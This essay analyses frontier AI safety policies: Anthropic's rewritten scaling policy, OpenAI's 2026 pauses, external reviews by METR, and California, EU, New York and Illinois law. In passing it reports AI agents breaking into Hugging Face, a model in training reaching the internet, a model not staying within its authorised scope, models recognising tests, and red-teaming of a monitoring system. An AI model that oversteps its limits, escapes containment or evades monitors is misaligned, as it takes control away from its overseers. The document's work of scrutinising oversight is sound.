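Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also worried about the incentives the old policy created. Williams and Freund explain that declaring a model had reached a high threshold could have forced Anthropic to pay for very expensive safeguards or stop work. This gave the company a reason not to declare it, and readers could then get a misleading picture of the risk.

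Nine months after dropping the duty to pause, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for accelerating AI research. This fits the argument but is weak evidence for it, because the planned share sale gave the company another reason to make the announcement. Anthropic could also have dealt with the incentive by letting an outside body decide whether a model had reached a threshold.

### Had the old promise been conditional all along?

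Many people had understood the old policy as a binding promise, and after the rewrite some complained that Anthropic had made it look firmer than it was. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic gave this impression and failed to correct it, though they largely accept its reasons for the change. Karnofsky has said the biggest change in the new version is the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause.

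Anthropic had explicitly promised to pause training, so "implied" is too weak a word. Even the new policy's change log describes the 2024 version as maintaining "our commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

Anthropic's defenders are right that the promise had exceptions, but these differed greatly between versions. In 2023, the exception was for an emergency on the scale of a global catastrophe, so the promise was unconditional in nearly all ordinary circumstances. From October 2024, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protections. This made the promise conditional on competitors' behaviour, but readers could easily miss the condition because the main text still described a commitment.

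A conditional promise still applies until its condition is met. In February 2026, Anthropic changed its policy before it had to choose between pausing and invoking the footnote, and it did not claim that a rival's conduct had triggered the exception. The change was therefore a new decision rather than the use of a freedom Anthropic had always had.

A harsher objection is that a promise never bound a company if the company drops it when competition makes it hard to keep. A promise to pause is needed only when a company has reasons to continue. Still, the old policy did affect what Anthropic did. The company says it developed its increasingly accurate classifiers for dangerous requests to comply with the ASL-3 standard. That is Anthropic's own account, but it is plausible. It suggests that the policy worked as a deadline for achievable safeguards, though it does not show that the policy could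 have stopped the company from training a model.

### GovAI's assessment

Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively to the new policy and became more positive as they studied it. They saw three options for Anthropic: keep the promise and pause, keep the promise and use the exception when the time came, or drop the promise and explain why. They thought the last was best, because using the exception would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.

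They still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a clear promise to pause would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. A report in which Anthropic concluded that the risk was too high and then justified going ahead would not get the same reaction. They were less worried than other critics partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

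Anthropic had options between an open-ended duty to pause and no duty. Williams and Freund suggest that it could have promised minimum spending or staffing for its safety goals, or required its board to approve the release of models above a certain level. It could also have kept the duty to pause and borrowed METR's rule that a company using an exception must admit that its scaling is no longer safe. Anthropic did keep part of that rule by promising to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks, but it no longer has to treat this as an exception to a duty to stop.

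Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises but not the added reporting. They think Anthropic should push harder for regulation, given its own belief that no company can solve the problem alone.

### OpenAI's pauses in August 2026

OpenAI's framework faced the next serious test when the company warned on 7 August that Astra might be Critical and paused any work on the model that did not meet its new security requirements. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI stressed that this assessment was preliminary and that it had not classified the model as Critical.

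Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed a wider slowdown. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI attributed the added urgency to its agents' break-in at Hugging Face and the evidence that Astra might be Critical.

The published framework permitted these pauses but did not clearly require them. Under the framework, OpenAI must halt development when a model reaches Critical, and it had not yet decided that Astra had. It had previously applied the full High safeguards to models when it could not rule out that they had reached High. If it had been equally cautious here, it would have halted all further development of Astra until it had specified a Critical standard. It may have regarded its new security requirements as that standard, in which case it could continue any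 work that met them.

The two-week pause also went further than the framework by covering models other than Astra. The framework played a part in the decision because the concern about Critical abilities came from it. But OpenAI's thresholds measure what a model can do, not incidents such as the break-in. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI considered its framework, written largely in 2023, out of date for models that can hack by themselves.

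Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said that in practice teams had to bring their training runs up to the new requirements and could not proceed for "as long as it takes to get there", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. This halting condition is stricter than a fixed delay because it doesn't expire. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, likewise argued that what matters is whether companies give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that there is no assurance that OpenAI or Anthropic will do so.

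OpenAI classified Astra as Critical in September. If it halted development again at that point, the halt was too short or too little publicized for outsiders to notice.

### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

After a model in training reached the internet on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reported.

The framework played no visible part in this stop. OpenAI was responding to a failure of containment, and no test had shown that a model had crossed a new threshold. Arguably, the framework required some response anyway. If the model was Critical, OpenAI had to keep the risk sufficiently low during development, and the model's ability to reach the internet suggested that the safeguards were inadequate. But nobody outside the company could tell from the framework that such an incident would lead to a stop, or how long the stop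 would last.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November, OpenAI gave Astra as an example of holding back a model "when we need more time to meet our safety standards".

This decision comes closest to what the framework was written for. OpenAI promises not to release a High or Critical model until it has sufficiently minimised the risk. Such models may need safeguards against misalignment as well as misuse. If OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the safeguards were inadequate and recommended more work, the company was following its policy. "Our safety standards" could also mean the newer internal rules, which OpenAI had not published as a finished replacement for the framework. The policy therefore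 permitted the decision, but the public explanation does not make clear whether the policy required it.

### Anthropic's delay from November to January

Anthropic postponed the start of its next frontier model's pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. According to Mathur, Amodei said that neither a safety or security incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay. The company had raised the standards it wanted to meet before training and needed time to protect its weights and improve the model's alignment.

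It also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Staff had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, which Amodei said was typical of what AI was uncovering across the industry. That figure is a fairly strong reason for a delay, whatever the policy required, though it does not show how many of the issues were serious.

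Three weeks before Amodei announced the delay, Anthropic had declared that it expected future models to double the pace of AI progress. Under February's Appendix A, this could have made a delay compulsory if Anthropic had also had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model. It seems unlikely to have had that evidence, since Amodei described the leading American companies as often only a few months apart. The policy left Anthropic free to pause, but in Mathur's account, Amodei did not attribute the delay to it.

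The old policy would probably have had a larger effect. Anthropic had used the same doubling to define its highest threshold for AI research, and its plans for models at that level involved security against state attackers. A delay under those rules would have lasted until the security was good enough, which could have taken far longer than six weeks. Anthropic had decided it could not promise to make that kind of open-ended pause alone.

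Its decision to slow down anyway is consistent with the reasoning behind the rewrite. A company can give up six weeks of a lead that it measures in months and still be ahead, and it can choose when to do so. But the delay weakens any claim that competition prevents a company from slowing down alone. OpenAI had already paused twice that year.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that stopping or pausing AI development altogether was "both infeasible and undesirable", but that developers needed to slow down enough to proceed safely. He added that if Anthropic ever stopped believing it was possible to build AI safely, "we would stop". That would be a much broader stop than the one in the old policy, but it depends entirely on what the company's leaders believe.

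Amodei also announced that Anthropic would try a smaller restriction. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company would not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. It could still use the model for security and safety work once it had cleared the model for internal use. Amodei wants the law to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, and he said Anthropic might extend its own.

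## Who checks compliance and who can change the policy

Most promises in a frontier safety policy concern tests, security and internal use that only staff can see. Customers cannot tell, for example, whether Anthropic keeps a new model out of capabilities research for 14 days. So it matters who inside the company decides whether it has complied, whether outsiders can check that decision, and how easily the company can change a promise it doesn't want to keep.

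### Who decides at Anthropic

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions about training and release, checks major contracts against the policy, and makes sure the work has enough resources. The officer also receives reports of breaches, proposes amendments, and makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". This is a lot of power for one person, who can decide what an unclear sentence in the policy means, propose rewriting it, and receive an employee's complaint that the decision was wrong.

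Staff experts draft each Risk Report and ask colleagues, and usually trusted outsiders, to look for weaknesses. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will do about training and release. After deciding, they send the report, the criticism and their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. These two bodies must approve the report only if it relies heavily on comparisons with rivals.

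The policy gives the board no explicit power to reverse an ordinary decision, but the board could still do so through its general authority over the company, which includes the power to replace the chief executive. The Trust has less direct power. Version 3.2, in April 2026, let it require an external review of all or part of a Risk Report, gave it the final say over the choice of reviewers, and entitled it to regular briefings. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Trust had not asked for a review of the August 2026 report, and should at least do so next time.

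Staff who suspect a breach, such as a model being tested less thoroughly than the Risk Report claims, can tell the officer or an executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one board member must receive it. The company promises to investigate promptly and to protect the person who complained from retaliation. The board gets a quarterly update on all complaints, including those the company found to be wrong.

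In March 2026, Anthropic announced that it had also added a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a breach. This is sensible because an employee may notice something odd without knowing whether the policy forbids it. If a confirmed breach involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must tell the board promptly, but it says only that it "may" tell the public.

Anthropic has also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. Staff probably still have to protect confidential information, so an engineer could say that she was worried but might not be able to publish the test results behind her concern.

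### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers

OpenAI's April 2025 framework gives the board a clearer role. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations but cannot overrule anyone, and the chief executive or a delegate decides on them. The board's Safety and Security Committee can then review the decision and demand information about it, and the board can reverse it.

OpenAI's employees can ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the group's recommendation, and can report suspected breaches under the company's general policy on raising concerns. All of this could change when OpenAI finishes rewriting the framework.

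Google DeepMind leaves these decisions to internal councils. The February 2025 version of its framework named several that might approve a response when a model reached an alert level. One of them, the AGI Safety Council, would also review how the company was applying the framework. But the framework did not specify who could overrule a council, and an outsider who thought a decision was wrong would have trouble working out who was responsible for it.

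Microsoft gives the decision to the executives who run its AI governance programme, or to their delegates. G42 has a governance board of its own senior officers. In each of these companies, the people who first rule on compliance work for the company, and most of them have careers or shares that depend on its success. Even if they are honest, this is a good reason to have someone else check their rulings.

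### When outsiders must review a Risk Report

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The table shows who sees each report under version 3.4 of the policy and what they can do in response.

| Reader | What they see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The report and the feedback on it | Approve it, and decide on training and release |
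| Board and Trust | The report, the internal feedback and the decision | Approve it if comparisons with rivals play a major part; the Trust can also require an external review |
| At least 200 employees | The unredacted report | Object if the public version leaves out too much |
| Other staff with regular clearance | A minimally redacted report | Report a possible breach |
| Reviewers in a full external review | Everything, except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons | Publish their criticism |
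| The public | A redacted version, with each redaction disclosed | Compare it with what the reviewers publish |

A full external review is compulsory only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic has concluded that it crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research. Redactions are significant if a reasonable safety researcher could not tell from the public version whether to agree with Anthropic.

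The second condition requires only one of the officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust to decide that the redactions are significant. The first depends on Anthropic's own conclusion, so the company can avoid a compulsory review by deciding that its models fall just short of the threshold. The Trust can demand a review, which partly closes this gap if the Trust is willing to use that power.

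The rules require reviewers to know how tests of dangerous abilities can mislead, and their success must not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies continuing to work with them. Their organisation cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. The people doing the review, and everyone above them in their organisation, cannot be related to, romantically involved with or living with Anthropic staff, though the rules would allow a reviewer to be a close friend of the person who wrote the report.

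Anthropic must send the report to the reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. The reviewers assess the reasoning and the redactions, and may criticise how the company treated them during the review. They must keep confidential information secret, but Anthropic cannot otherwise restrict what they publish. The review normally arrives after the chief executive and the officer have made their decision, so it cannot delay that decision, though it can embarrass them or influence the next one. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may later require this.

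Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its AI research threshold. This makes these rules harder to apply because the announcement was based on future models, so there may be no "highly capable" model to make a review compulsory. But the measures Anthropic plans for this threshold separately include outside review of its Risk Reports by at least one "disinterested" party. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news article, cites the Financial Times for the claim that Anthropic has activated part of its policy. If that part includes these measures, the next Risk Report, due by February 2027, should get an outside review whether or not it covers a highly capable model.

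### What METR found in its reviews

METR reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments before any of these rules existed. For a pilot in October 2025, METR saw an unredacted report on the risk that a model would sabotage the company's work. Anthropic also shared a draft critique by its own Alignment Stress-Testing Team, answered written questions and let METR interview key employees. The critique was especially useful because it could show METR where Anthropic's own staff thought the argument was weak.

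The reviews have been mixed. In March 2026, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly in its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. In May it was much more critical of the February Risk Report's section on automated research. It objected partly to the survey of staff, because earlier research by METR (2026) had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of the work. By November, Anthropic was treating this kind of acceleration as the reason it had met its threshold.

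METR reviewed two sections of the August 2026 Risk Report that autumn. The first section, on misalignment, uses eight claims to argue that catastrophic harm is unlikely. These include claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the company has considered the relevant threats thoroughly enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. It also includes Claude's review of the assessment. Claude might well find mistakes, but its approval is not independent evidence that Claude is trustworthy.

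Jurkovic and colleagues described their October review of this section as relatively lightweight. Without other internal data, they could test whether the claims supported the conclusion but had no good way to check the measurements behind those claims. After hearing from Anthropic, they made small changes, including an improvement to their method, and said their conclusions had not changed.

The November review, which covered the section on automated research, was more thorough because METR also had the internal data from its study of research speed. METR concluded that the risk from the models of 15 July was low, but that they might already have crossed the threshold. These two findings are consistent because a warning threshold is supposed to come before serious danger.

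The disagreement over the threshold matters because if Anthropic had concluded that those models crossed it, they would have counted as "highly capable", and a significantly redacted report would have required a full external review. METR's own terms were more restrictive, because Anthropic could redact any non-public information.

Anthropic told METR that the redactions to its accompanying study of research speed were meant to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish gave the same reason in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat. He accepted that "we redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give others a roadmap. This is a serious argument, since a safety review that helped every developer go faster could do more harm than good. But the redacted material included METR's analysis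 of possible bottlenecks, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Readers need that analysis to judge whether the acceleration will continue, so they mostly have to trust METR on this question.

Other developers have also given METR access, though their policies did not require it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, none of the redacted information it had was important to its conclusions. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

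### The September pledges

Amodei promised on 12 September 2026 that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Six days later, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said it expected these evaluators to follow decisions as staff made them and check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments. This differs from reviewing a finished report. Someone with access to internal records could, for example, see whether staff had used a new model for capabilities research during the 14-day restriction.

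Anthropic's first partner was Accenture, a consulting firm whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. Both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic is paying Accenture, though it says pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026). Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has some interest in customers believing the models are safe.

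METR's arrangement is easier to defend, because METR takes no money from Anthropic. Its six embedded employees began work in October, about a month after the pledge. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague, but the six cannot share what they learn even with METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets, since METR also works with its competitors, but it also means the six cannot ask most of their METR colleagues to check their reasoning.

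OpenAI took longer. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reported in October that OpenAI had not yet presented a plan. Its agreements came in mid-November, about nine weeks after the pledge, and gave less access than Altman had promised. By early December, Anthropic had largely delivered the access it promised, at least to METR, while OpenAI had delivered part of what it promised.

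Neither company has given its evaluators the power to stop anything. Anthropic wants them to share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public, so their influence depends on others acting on what they publish. Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect two months before the pledge, also doesn't include the arrangement. Anthropic could therefore end the arrangement when the contracts allow, without amending the policy or explaining the change in its change log.

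### Reviewing compliance itself

A company can publish an excellent risk assessment and still break its policy, for example by releasing the model before the right people have approved it. In a 2025 paper, *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood and colleagues proposed that an independent reviewer check whether a company is following its own policy. They compared options for who would do the review, what information the reviewer would see, how much would be published and how the findings would affect later decisions. A company could start with a minimal review and make it more ambitious over time. They acknowledged that reviews cost money, could expose secrets and might damage a company's reputation, but thought that practices from other industries could reduce these problems.

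Anthropic promises to commission a third party about once a year to assess whether it followed the main procedures in its responsible scaling policy. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", and the policy does not require Anthropic to publish the review.

This could catch some failures. In 2024 it would probably have caught the tests that finished three days late, but the missing elicitation mattered more, and a reviewer might have treated that as a question of substance. A reviewer could also confirm that the chief executive had received and approved the February 2026 Risk Report without noticing that one of its conclusions lacked adequate support.

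Such a reviewer also has less to check when a policy contains fewer fixed rules. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes flexibility as the fundamental design principle of the 2026 rewrite. A reviewer can easily check whether a report came out within six months, but can much less easily judge whether Anthropic made "a strong attempt" to keep changes in its safeguards from increasing the risk.

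### How outsiders grade the policies

Several groups grade the published texts. Stelling scored the twelve policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. Most companies had not stated in numbers how much risk they would accept, or looked systematically for dangers that nobody had yet thought of.

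SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, gave similar marks in July 2025. Anthropic got 35 percent, OpenAI 33, Meta 22, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 18. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index also put Anthropic first for its safety framework, with a B-. That grade sounds much better than 35 percent largely because the scales differ. SaferAI compares AI companies with the standards of older, more dangerous industries, while a panel's letter grade depends more on what the experts think is reasonable to expect.

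The two assessments also cover different texts. Anthropic's 35 percent is for a 2025 policy that still contained a duty to pause, while the Future of Life Institute graded the 2026 rewrite. Both assessments show which company has promised more, but a company that broke half of its promises could still get a good mark.

Organisations that grade these policies sometimes penalise a company for changing its policy. In October 2024, SaferAI lowered its rating of Anthropic from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5 because the second version of Anthropic's policy had replaced specific commitments with more general ones. The lower rating does not seem to have deterred Anthropic, which has since made the policy even less specific.

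### Who can change the policy

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The Trust can object but cannot veto a change. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and record what changed. The public may therefore get no advance notice, and the policy does not provide for outside comments on a draft.

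OpenAI promised in April 2025 to review its framework at least once a year. Its Safety Advisory Group advises the company's leaders on proposed changes, and the leaders decide. At both companies, the executives who have to follow the rules play a leading part in changing them.

Anthropic keeps good records of its policy changes by the standards of voluntary policies. It keeps old versions online and has published marked-up comparisons for most of the smaller revisions. It lists none for the February 2026 rewrite, where readers needed one most, although it published its reasons for the change. It then issued four more versions in less than five months. Version 3.4, from July, was still the latest in METR's November index.

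Even small revisions can matter. Until July 2026, all Anthropic staff with regular clearance were supposed to get the full Risk Report. The policy now requires sharing it with a selected group of at least 200 employees. Anthropic said it needed more secrecy as the company grew, but the change means fewer people can notice if the public version omits something important.

The same revision clarified the threshold for automated research. Suppose progress would have fallen from ten points a year to five without AI, but AI keeps it at ten. AI has doubled the pace relative to what it would have been, but under the July wording this doesn't count, because progress isn't speeding up overall. Anthropic reasoned that the trend would probably continue at the same pace rather than accelerate, which is a fair reading of the threshold's purpose. But the new wording took effect only a week before 15 July,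 the date of the models Anthropic assessed in its August report. Nobody has shown that the change affected the result, but longer notice would have let outsiders test the wording before the company relied on it.

### Two tests in May 2025

Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. In 2023 it had promised to define ASL-4 first, but on 31 March 2025 it replaced that promise with one to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards.

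Anthropic's reply that the 2023 policy was outdated is procedurally correct, since a company that has amended its policy must follow the new text. Its reason for the amendment also has some merit, because a model may become dangerous in biology long before it can automate research. But the old promise was meant to make Anthropic describe the next danger before it had a model that might be close to it, and Anthropic dropped the promise shortly before it was due.

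The second change, which Anthropic called a minor revision, came on 14 May, eight days before the release. The ASL-3 security standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic now excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state had recruited them. A senior engineer who planned to steal and sell the weights, for example, could have been covered before the change but not after it.

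The company gave its reasons in the change log. Its biological concern was that large numbers of people would use an unguarded model, and it thought a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to lead to that. It also thought that the number of employees who could steal the weights was too small to affect the risk much. For automated research, the main danger was that the model would sabotage the company from inside, which does not require anyone to steal it.

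The argument about research is convincing, but the one about biology is weaker because a single employee could publish the weights and give everyone a copy without safeguards. Even if few employees are capable of stealing the weights, the risk may not be negligible. If 50 people could do so and each had a 0.1 percent chance of doing it in a year (invented figures), the chance of at least one theft would be about 5 percent (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). Anthropic would need to show that the chance per person was much lower than 0.1 percent, or that its other controls would stop them.

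Anthropic did not state in the change log whether its security would have met the older wording. The company had little reason to change the standard so close to the release if its security already met it. If its security fell short, the amendment allowed Anthropic to announce that it had met ASL-3 without first closing the gap. The change was public and went through the company's own procedure, so a review limited to procedural compliance would have found nothing wrong.

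## What the law now requires and can enforce

Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, and no regulator had a say in the change. Large developers still write the standards in the frameworks they publish under California law. They could make the same change today, but they would have to publish their reasons within 30 days. The state could fine a developer that left its standard unchanged and then failed to meet it.

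### How SB 53 makes a company's own rules binding

California's legislators observed in SB 53 that the major developers had already made published frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported enough, or consistently. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must now "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The requirement to "comply with" the framework makes breaking it a violation of state law.

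The duty applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The count includes any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning applied to an earlier model. A developer is covered as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold.

SB 53 requires the framework to describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including safeguards, the security of unreleased weights, the use of outside assessors and the risks of internal use, but it sets no minimum for any of them. The framework must describe the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer", so a company could set its only biological threshold at a model that makes a weapon with no human help. If a model fell just short of that, the state would have little basis for claiming that the company had broken its framework.

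Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. SB 53 has no rule for counting violations, so it is unclear whether a developer that skips the same test on three models has broken the law once or three times.

California had considered stricter rules. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called its successor, SB 53, "very light-touch" and much narrower. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), a record of the bill's versions, shows that one draft would have required annual independent audits from 2030, a requirement the legislature dropped.

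Some other duties in SB 53 do not depend on what the company has promised. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. The public cannot use a records request to obtain the summaries sent to the office.

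Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow enough that the theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury. No injuries were reported when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so the most likely ground for reporting that incident would be the rule about models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. That rule excludes tests designed to produce such behaviour and requires evidence of a materially higher catastrophic risk, so it is arguable whether the break-in had to be reported.

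### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act applies to more models than California's law does. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and has no revenue condition. Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risk, and signing the Code of Practice is one way to show that they are doing so.

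The Code still lets developers write their own thresholds, which it calls risk tiers. In the passage METR quotes, each tier must be measurable and defined by what a model can do. At least one must be a tier "that has not been reached by the model", so a signatory always has to describe the next level of danger before its model reaches it. Anthropic dropped a similar promise of its own in March 2025. The requirement that tiers be measurable would also be awkward for a company that admits it has trouble measuring its own threshold for AI research.

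Signatories must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed or they cannot find anyone suitable. A company could abuse the second exception, though it would have to show that it had looked for suitable evaluators.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand documents, test a model itself, and require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. The Commission enforces the AI Act, not the Code, so it can fine a company that never signed the Code, and a signatory can argue that it met the Act in some other way.

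### New York and Illinois

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of the wording of California's law, including the list of ten subjects and the duty to comply. The main difference is that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will collect the reports, charge developers for its costs and write further rules, which could require more reporting. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

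Legislators weakened the New York law before it took effect. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, an amendment cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of what they had been. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* notes that the law relies on transparency and does not prescribe technical safeguards.

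Illinois went further in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that it is the only one of the three states to require an annual audit by an independent third party. (The firm also presents the anonymous reporting process for Illinois staff as an advance on California's, but SB 53 already requires one, with the same monthly and quarterly updates.)

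The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version that predates the signed one, describes how the audit would work. The auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted copies of everything the developer has published under the law, along with any other material reasonably needed for the audit. The developer may require the auditor to read it on the premises and take no notes. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary of the findings.

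Anthropic's own yearly compliance review can stay private. The Illinois report must describe any material departure from the law's requirements and the reasons for it. Those requirements include following the framework, so the auditor has to compare the developer's conduct with its promises.

| Regime | Main duty | Who sets the thresholds | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
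| California, SB 53 | Publish a framework and comply with it | The developer | Nobody routinely; the attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| European Union, AI Act and Code | Assess and reduce systemic risk | The developer, within the Code's rules if it signed | The Commission, and outside evaluators under the Code | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 |
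| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a framework and comply with it | The developer | An office in the Department of Financial Services; the attorney general can sue | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Publish a framework, comply with it and pay for an annual audit | The developer | An independent auditor; the attorney general can sue | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Audits from January 2028 |
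| White House accord | Internal controls and an outside auditor | The developer | An auditor and a committee of the company's board | None | September 2026 |

Members of the public cannot use these state laws to sue a developer for breaking its framework. Wilson Sonsini points out that Illinois and New York expressly bar such suits, while California lets only its attorney general seek penalties. California does let employees who work on safety risks sue if the company retaliates against them for reporting a danger.

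### Two documents, only one of them for the regulator

When the law penalizes companies for breaking their commitments, they have a reason to make weaker ones. Anthropic and OpenAI can make weaker commitments in the separate documents they wrote for regulators, Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, while keeping their voluntary policies.

Keeping a voluntary policy separate from the compliance framework lets a company decide which of its promises a state can enforce. The company may have innocent reasons for the split, such as wanting to discuss dangers that the law does not cover, or to try out a promise before a court can hold it to the exact wording. Anthropic's compliance framework is also broader than its voluntary policy in some areas, such as cyberattacks.

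Anthropic's voluntary policy and the compliance framework differ most clearly on internal use. The voluntary policy addresses it through a sabotage threshold, Risk Reports and, in rare circumstances, a delay in development. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate whose criticisms thezvi reproduces, complains that the compliance framework has "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments". Amodei replied that Anthropic needed the flexibility.

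Even if Calvin is right, Anthropic could still be complying with SB 53. The law requires a framework to describe how the company assesses and manages the risks of internal use, and how it reviews its safeguards before using a model extensively. A company can describe a process in which managers "consider" the risks without promising that any finding would stop them from going ahead. The state could penalise a company for leaving the subject out, but probably not for describing a weak process.

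Several of Anthropic's more specific promises therefore have no legal force unless the compliance framework repeats them. These include giving at least 200 employees the unredacted Risk Report and waiting 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research, though the wait is not even in the voluntary policy. The same caution applies to OpenAI's promise to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards, because that promise is in the Preparedness Framework.

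The state has some power over the voluntary documents. SB 53 forbids a developer to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its management of that risk, even outside the official framework. If Anthropic claimed in a Risk Report to have run a test it had skipped, the attorney general could sue over the claim. A promise that the company meant but later abandoned would be much harder to call false. The law also excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

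### One missed test under four laws

Suppose a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue promises in its published framework to test each new model for help with biological weapons before staff use it widely. In March 2028, it gives a new model to thousands of employees without running the test. The test finally takes place in May, just before the company releases the model in America and Europe, and finds nothing alarming. (The company and its revenue are invented.)

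**California** could seek up to $1 million because the developer broke its framework. If the company also stated at release that it had followed the framework throughout, that statement might be a second violation, with a penalty of up to another $1 million. With annual revenue of $50 billion, the company takes in $1 million roughly every ten minutes. SB 53 does not give the state power to order the test or take the model away from staff.

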